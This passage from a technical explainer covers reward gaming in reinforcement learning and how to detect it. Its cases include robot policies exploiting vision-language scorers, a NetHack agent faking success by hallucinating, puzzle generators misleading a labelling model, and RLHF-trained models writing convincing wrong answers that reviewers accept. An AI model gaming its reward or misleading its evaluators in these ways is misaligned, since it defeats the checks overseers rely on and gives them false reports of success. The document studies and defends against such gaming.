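When optimisation is weak, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean score of type c − mean score of all rollouts)/β]

An outcome therefore grows if its mean score is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all rollouts was 0.32, so both should grow as the other failures decline.

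A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. It assigns each rollout the mean score for its type, which is about 0.18 for other failures, and sets 1/β to 1.

| | Starting share | Mean score | exp(score) | Share × exp(score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58% |

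The new shares are the products divided by their total, 1.408. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements by Luo and colleagues. For their own prediction, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 actual rollouts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

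The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For one of the other rewards, it predicted a rise of 27.7 points in success, and the actual rise was 15.5. Reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, whereas training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then rated them with publicly available scorers. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. When they then applied best-of-n sampling to fresh answers, increasing n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

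Mean scores are a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores, strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction predicted from the means.

CriticHack reports strong optimisation in a second set of experiments, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An ordinary plot of the success rate would have shown this. The same fault in a scorer can therefore go unnoticed while success rises or cause an obvious collapse, depending on how strongly training optimises the score.

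In these experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 combinations of task, scorer, training run and distracting object. In the 26 combinations for which the team could calculate a prediction, the predicted and measured changes in these failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

### When only some rollouts compete

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other kind of rollout, so its score should be compared with the overall mean. A second simulated task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby, needed a narrower comparison. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the team swapped the two cubes, it largely switched to stacking the other one. Training that favours one position therefore turns correct stacks into wrong ones or the reverse, so the scores to compare are those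 of correct and wrong stacks.

When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When the team put the target in the second position instead, training with the same scorer eliminated wrong stacks.

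A third arrangement put the target back in the first position but trained on a mixture of near-red and blue decoys. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red target, and across the mixture its scores favoured the target's position. The team predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and they again fell to zero. The scorer and the task were the same in all three arrangements, so neither a scorer's general accuracy nor its record on a task is enough to determine whether a particular training setup is safe.

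### A check before training

Since the rule uses only the starting policy's behaviour, a team can apply it before spending anything on training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the scorer that will supply the reward.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they could replace. If the wrong-object mean is higher, expect these failures to grow.

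The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, while a single training run took 5,040. In simulation, the labels come from the recorded positions of objects, and on a physical robot, a person can label the trials by watching the videos. Luo and colleagues tried this on the 120 Franka trials of the starting policy. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the same warning sign appeared on real video.

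The gap between the average reward for a type of failure and the average for all rollouts doesn't reliably predict how much those failures will grow. Under Robometer's published recipe, with its reward rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, wrong-drawer failures received an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for all rollouts. That gap is much smaller than with the plain success probability, but wrong-drawer failures increased by about as much.

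### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check gives a warning, the reward has to change. Scoring each video under both the requested instruction and one that names the wrong drawer, then subtracting the second score from the first, made the reward worse. Robometer often scored successes higher under the wrong-drawer instruction, so after the subtraction a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time.

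The repair that worked edits the frames before Robometer scores them. After each rollout, the program returns to the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and redraws the frame. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the edited frames show a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that never moved, so there is no apparent progress to reward.

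With the re-rendered reward, the mean score of wrong-drawer failures in the starting policy's rollouts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

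Two further experiments showed that resetting the objects was essential. When the team redrew the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures grew on both tasks. In stacking, two of the three policies trained this way ended with a single success in 128 rollouts, down from 24 before training. The team also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the starting policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so those would earn no reward. Successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 rollouts.

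The re-rendered reward needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. A policy trained in the simulator can then run on a physical robot, as the Franka trials show, but training on real camera images would need another method. Re-rendering might also cause problems in tasks where the robot must move an unnamed object out of the way, since the edited frames would put the object back.

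A team with labelled rollouts can train a small classifier to recognise success and use its output as the reward. In the second drawer layout, a classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the unwanted behaviour appears. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. It equals β log(A/B), where A is the average of exp(r/β) over rollouts with the behaviour and B is the same average over rollouts without it. In the simplified drawer example, subtracting about 0.32 from the score of each wrong-drawer failure would hold these failures at 14.1%. The penalty requires a detector that runs on every training rollout, and the policy may learn to game the detector instead.

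### How far the check can be trusted

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and its prediction held in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, marked with an asterisk, afterwards.

| Task | Reward | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object failures before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first layout | Robometer | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first layout | RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% |
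| Drawer, first layout | Robometer's published recipe | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first layout | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 14% → 16% |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first | Robometer | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target first | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 20% → 0% |
| Stacking, target second | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% |

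This record is more convincing than nine correct warnings would be because it includes both warnings and all-clears, and the stacking predictions could easily have failed. But the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and four of the studies share one starting policy. Nobody has shown that the check works equally well for a household robot among hundreds of objects.

The check's rollouts are a random sample, so they can also miss a failure that the starting policy rarely produces. If only one or two examples appear, they give a poor estimate of the mean score. Training can then produce a failure that was absent at the start.

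The biggest limitation is that someone has to name the failure in advance. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had thought to ask about the upper drawer. If they had labelled the drawer rollouts only as successes and failures, the same comparison would not have revealed it, because the failures as a whole averaged about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32.

The scores can help people find a failure type they haven't thought of. Luo and colleagues took 20,992 rollouts from the second drawer layout, recorded before, during and after training, and ranked them by Robometer score. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-drawer failures, so anyone who watched those 16 videos would have seen the problem.

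## People watching the rollouts

Someone who understands the task can watch rollouts and recognise a trick that nobody predicted, without simulator state or a list of expected failures. Several of the best-known cases of gaming were found this way. Watching can also explain a problem that another measure has revealed. Rentschler and Roberts read their policy's solutions after accuracy collapsed in a long training run, and saw that the reasoning was no longer connected to the problems. How much people notice depends on which rollouts they watch, what they can see and what they write down.

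### Choosing rollouts and recording verdicts

A random sample of rollouts gives a fair estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it can easily miss a rare one. If the policy games its scorer in a fraction q of its rollouts, the chance that n random rollouts contain no example is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, someone who watches 20 rollouts has a 36% chance of seeing no gaming. They would have to watch 59 to bring that chance below 5%.

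Gaming earns a high score, so researchers can find it faster by starting with the highest-scoring rollouts. Most of Luo and colleagues' 16 top-scoring videos were wrong-drawer failures, whereas 16 random videos would have contained about three at the rates measured for that cabinet layout. Training also makes high-scoring rollouts more common, so the top ones may show what the policy will soon do more often. A team also needs some random rollouts to estimate how common a behaviour is and to find good attempts that the scorer wrongly marked down.

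Seeing each video next to its score reveals scores that are too high and scores that are too low. Lee and colleagues did this for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. The model gave the top score of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above a towel. It gave only 2 to a video in which the robot had pulled a drawer open, as instructed.

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes how people evaluate rollouts in RoboArena, a benchmark that tests robot policies at several sites. An evaluator chooses a task and runs several policies from similar starting conditions without knowing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100, picks the better of two representative rollouts and writes a short reason, such as an unstable grasp or a shortcut. The reason is the most useful part for noticing gaming, because a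 clumsy robot and one that has found a trick could both score 20.

### The gripper in front of the camera

People were watching rollouts for signs of reward gaming before language models supplied rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents using a reward model that learned from human choices. A reviewer saw two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and could prefer one, call them equal or say that they couldn't be compared. Most answers took 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The team assumed that reviewers answered at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is much better.

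OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that had to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the gripper held nothing. The scorer was trained on the reviewers' judgments, so their mistake became part of the reward. The reviewers understood the task but couldn't judge depth well enough from a single flat image, so the team added thick white lines to the scene, which solved this particular problem.

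The timing of human review also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the scorer learned only part of the task, and the policy moved on to behaviour that no reviewer had judged. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The repetition becomes obvious only in a longer recording, because one or two seconds of such a rally would look like competent play.

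### A robot arm that lined up with the camera

In a 2025 course project, three Stanford students tested whether a policy could exploit a vision-language model in the same way. They used FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a red target. Gemma-3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, gave a numerical score to images of the scene. Agents trained with Gemma-3 had succeeded every time in a small grid maze and 93% of the time in a taxi game, but those tasks are two-dimensional and don't require judging depth, as FetchReach does.

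Before training, the students placed the gripper in different positions and compared Gemma-3's rewards with the true distance to the target. They reversed the sign of the distance, so a perfect scorer would have a correlation close to 1.

| Position of the gripper relative to the target | Correlation between reward and closeness |
|---|---|
| To the side, above or below, at the same depth | 0.6 |
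| Nearer to the camera or further from it | −0.2 |
| Random | 0.1 |

Part of the explanation is that all points on a line from the camera appear at the same place in the image, so a gripper well in front of the target can seem to touch it. Only cues such as apparent size and shadows reveal the difference, and Gemma-3 made little use of them. The low correlation for random positions suggests that its reward was only weakly related to distance in general.

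The students then trained a policy on this reward and confirmed from videos of its rollouts that it was exploiting the scorer's poor depth perception. To measure the effect, they ran the policy on 100 random targets and recorded where the gripper stopped. More than 80% of the final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. Because the camera viewed the scene at 45 degrees, the gripper's errors in the two horizontal directions had a correlation of 0.90. Only 7% of attempts ended close enough to the target to count as successes.

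The pattern also helps rule out explanations other than reward gaming. A policy that had not yet learned the task, or had learned from random errors, would be unlikely to stop along a line pointing at the camera.

To fix this, the students rendered half of the training simulations from the front and half from the side. A gripper that seems to touch the target from one side looks out of place from the other, so the trick stops working in about half of the rollouts. Success rose to 41%, 95% of attempts ended fairly close to the target, and the corridor disappeared.

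This is a student report on one environment. Training took about 35 hours, which limited the number of runs, and one passage gives the original success rate as 0% instead of 7%. The evidence that the agent gamed its reward is still strong, because the students predicted the weakness before training, saw it in the videos and largely removed it by changing the camera. But they also knew what to look for, having chosen FetchReach because it resembled the 2017 gripper task.

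### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In FetchReach, the simulator's success rate would have revealed the problem even if nobody had watched a video, but in the dungeon game *NetHack*, the success rate was part of the problem. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of the game's short messages, such as "The door opens." They trained a scorer on its preferences and added the scorer's output to the game's own reward.

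The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The environment gives the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded in about 30% of its attempts.

When the researchers inspected the agent's behaviour, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed. It then ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking it, and if the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

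Every number that a team would normally watch suggested a breakthrough. The success check was part of the reward, but keeping it separate would not have helped, because it would still have counted hallucinations as successes. Comparing the success rate with how deep the agent went would have exposed the trick immediately, if someone had thought to do it. After watching the agent, the researchers knew what to measure, and they tested a version of the task that counts a success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though it succeeded less often.

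Agents trained on the environment's reward alone did not find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model's preferences gave the agent new skills, which it could then use to exploit the faulty check. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing much of their meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon as intended. One agent behaving as intended is therefore weak evidence that another will, even if their setups are almost identical, so someone has to watch rollouts from each.

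### How other cases came to light

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers involved. The team behind the hallucinating agent reports there that it had a success rate of 40%, and that they also found the loophole by analysing rollouts.

The next case in the collection is ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution, and a second labels the skills the puzzle requires, such as recursion or string manipulation. ACES aims to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills.

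The researchers discovered the problem during an ablation, an experiment that removes or restricts part of a system to see what it contributes. In this one, they started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began to put a comment above its code with a long list of advanced skills that the puzzle supposedly needed, but the code was a simple, unrelated script. The labelling model copied the skills from the comment instead of analysing the code. Most categories filled up, so the archive seemed very diverse, but anyone who read a few entries could see that the comments and the code didn't match. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code. Researchers have also found similar tricks in other systems by reading the outputs, including stock phrases that get high scores from a judge model.

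Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make chatbots respond unsafely, had a similar problem. It ranked prompts by the probability a classifier assigned to the response being unsafe. The search produced prompts so strange that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive of prompts filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them one by one, which was harder to mislead. ACES and Rainbow Teaming both searched for high-scoring text instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, but a faulty judge distorted their results in much the same way.

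A rising training curve can also discourage people from watching the rollouts. Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight battles in *StarCraft II* saw rewards going up and assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched, they saw the agents leaving the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over and won the battles. This reward came from the game, not from a learned scorer, but the training curve was just as misleading.

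Some gaming is visible only across several rollouts. An OpenAI team trained a language model on a scorer that rewarded positive sentiment, and the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. A single story that ends with a wedding looks harmless, so a reader has to compare stories with different openings to notice the problem.

In these cases, people discovered gaming that nobody had anticipated. We can't tell from them how often people miss gaming, because Dharna and colleagues could collect only cases that somebody had noticed.

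### Where people and robot scorers disagree

Tian and colleagues measured how well people and three scorers agreed on real robot videos from RoboArena. If they nearly always agreed, there would be little reason to pay people to watch. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and from altered copies that imitate failures. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and assign rewards. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

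For each task, the researchers took every pair of rollouts that the human evaluator had scored differently and counted how often the scorer put them in the same order as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives three rollouts 90, 50 and 10 points, and the scorer swaps the last two. It gets two of the three pairs right, for an ordering accuracy of 0.67. Random guessing would average 0.5.

The three scorers' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or mid 0.60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools. The scorers were least reliable on the tasks where the quality of the movement matters most.

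The videos help explain the low figures. In one, which the researchers recorded on their own robot, two arms had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three scorers still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The rewards reflected progress on the task but took too little account of the damage along the way.

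The results show errors that a policy might learn to exploit, but they are not evidence of gaming, because no policy was trained on these scorers in the comparison. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, which added up the rewards from every time step. If the videos differed in length, a slow attempt could receive more reward than a quick one of the same quality.

The researchers also tested whether human feedback could improve GVL. Summaries of the evaluators' written reasons made little difference. Adding videos of the failures raised ordering accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but didn't help with tool use. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10% when the examples also showed how the reward should change during a failed attempt. Recordings marked with the moment of failure are therefore worth keeping along with the verdict.

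### Cost and small samples

Short clips are cheap to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. But their reviewers saw only seconds of behaviour at a time, and many tasks can't be judged so quickly. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid reviewers $1.50 to $3 to check each answer about a long text, and allowed them up to three minutes per answer. At that rate, checking 250 answers costs $375 to $750 and takes up to 12.5 hours.

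With physical robots, producing the rollouts takes more work than watching them, because someone has to reset the scene, match the starting conditions and keep the robot from doing damage. A team that already records its training rollouts avoids most of this extra work by reviewing the recordings. Even then, nobody can watch every rollout, so some researchers use a second model to review them.

Small samples are better for discovering a type of failure than for measuring how much it has grown. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25% of rollouts. A reviewer watching 20 random videos would expect to see about three such failures before training and five afterwards, a difference that chance alone often produces. It makes sense to watch a few dozen rollouts first, then define any suspicious behaviour precisely and count it in several hundred, using a program if possible.

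### The reviewer's blind spots

Watching more rollouts doesn't help if reviewers see only what the scorer sees. The reviewers in 2017 judged the gripper from a single camera, and thousands more clips from it would have shown the same illusion. A second camera angle gives reviewers a view the policy has not learned to fake. For written answers, the equivalent is checking quotations against the original document.

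Reviewers with the right evidence can still reach the wrong verdict, especially under time pressure. Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave language models with about 7 billion parameters two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried one scorer trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

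The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

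| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot scorer | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, but reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs. On questions with two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The reviewers weren't putting in less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

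The reviewers' comments suggest why they accepted more mistakes. Before training, a model might argue for one answer at first and the other by the end. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a reviewer wrote. Wen and colleagues concluded that developers who spot-check a few outputs could also miss the problem.

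The cause of these results is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they corrected and repeated one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems.

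Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models better at misleading people, but it matters less for whether reviewers can recognise gaming. If bugs made the rewards easy to exploit, training produced the kind of policy that reviewers need to catch, and people accepted many of its mistakes. The error rates before training, which don't depend on how the reinforcement learning went, were already between 31% and 43%.

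A few approved outputs are therefore weak evidence that a policy is sound, at least when the material is difficult and reviewers have little time. A team can measure its reviewers' error rate by mixing in outputs it knows are wrong. If reviewers accept 40% of those, they will probably miss a similar share of equally convincing mistakes elsewhere.

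## Disagreement between independent scorers

Human reviewers are slow and miss convincing mistakes, so many teams also check the training scorer against other models. A trick that exploits one scorer's errors should not raise the score from a model with different errors. For example, if the training scorer rewards invented statistics, a policy that learns to invent them will get a higher reward, but a second scorer without this weakness won't score it any higher. A widening gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of gaming, even when nobody can measure true success.

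Teams use extra scorers in two ways. An ensemble combines several scorers into the training reward to make gaming harder. A reference panel stays outside the reward, and its judge models only grade the policy's outputs at checkpoints. Once a scorer is part of the reward, its high scores are no longer independent evidence, because training optimizes the policy to get them. The simplest outside check is a single judge, such as the oracle that Yao and colleagues ran only at evaluation time, but the result then depends on that judge's errors.

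*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. It tracks the gap between their scores and the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. The sign of gaming is a growing gap, because a judge that is always 0.1 points more generous would produce a constant one.

The second scorer can be the same model as the first, as long as its errors differ. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, but the training judge had a planted bias, such as favoring answers that contain self-praise. When the policy learned to exploit the bias, the biased judge's reward kept rising while the other judge's stalled or fell.

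### Credits that the whole panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used an outside panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to track gaming on each rubric criterion. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the scorer credited. In each field, one run used a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the panel applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers to 300 test questions.

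The team's main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only new credits, meaning criteria that the training scorer credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the scorer newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three judges accept the first, two of the three reject the second, and all three reject the last two. A criterion counts toward the exploitation rate only if all three judges reject it, so the rate is (2 + 1)/10 = 30%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 60%.

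| Field | Weak scorer | Strong scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies trained on the medical questions with the weak scorer also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in gaming. Suppose one checkpoint brings 60 points of deserved new credit and 40 of undeserved, and a later one brings 20 and 40. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. In these runs, though, the reward curves suggest gaming. The weak scorer's reward rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The strong scorer's reward stayed close to the panel's.

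The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs, then sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the scorer credited something the answer had left unsaid. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. The weak scorer gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

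The panel makes mistakes too. The team compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 out of 100 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training scorer did almost as well on its own, with 80.2 and 80.1, while the weak scorer got 76.3 and 74.5. The panel is therefore a credible check on the weak scorer. When the panel disagrees with the strong scorer, it is much less clear which is wrong, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% may partly reflect the panel's own errors.

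### The reward never turned down

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training scorer nor a panel member, graded the answers. The policy trained with the weak scorer rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but by these scores it lost about 20%. The policy trained with the strong scorer reached 0.316 by step 450.

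The weak scorer's reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it could not be used to tell when to stop. The panel's reward peaked at step 250, fairly close to the HealthBench peak. More than half of the training run was wasted, but the policy did not collapse and still finished well above where it started.

Having three leading models grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint is expensive. The team therefore developed the self-internalization gap, which needs only the rubrics and the policy's own probabilities:

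1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy gives these answers when it has the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy answers an ordinary question much as it would if given the rubric.

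In medicine, the starting model earned 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so when the gap moves towards zero, answers written without it are becoming more like good ones. With a weak scorer, this progress stopped partway through training and sometimes reversed. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

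The gap closely followed the panel's reward in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak scorer, they peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the largest policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The result is promising, but every policy came from the same model family, and the team trained each setup only once.

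### Judges that share a faulty rubric

The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap both depend on the rubric being sound. In the medical run with the strong scorer, neither showed a problem through the end of training. The researchers then asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

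| | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the conflict. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. The policy met more of the criteria for what to include and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid.

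Training with a stronger scorer reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. Policies trained with the weak scorer lost 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with the strong scorer lost 0.95 and 0.31.

The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may have increased their preference for the starting model. No human experts compared the same answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Still, the same three models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so using judges from different companies doesn't protect against a fault in the grading question they all receive. A panel should also grade some answers without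 the training rubric.

### Several scorers inside the reward

Earlier work on chatbots put the extra scorers into the reward itself. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with five small scorers, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

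| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer that exploits one scorer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mean favours the exploit, while the two cautious rules favour the sound answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression:

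combined reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) over the scorers)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. The expression approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A team that lets its policy move further from the starting policy should therefore combine its scorers more cautiously.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers per question. Taking the mean score did not prevent it when the team deliberately reversed 25% of the training labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality.

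Running several full scorers takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead gave one network three small output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This achieved a gold score similar to that of a full ensemble of three. But the three outputs rely on the same internal representation of the text, so they are likely to share its errors.

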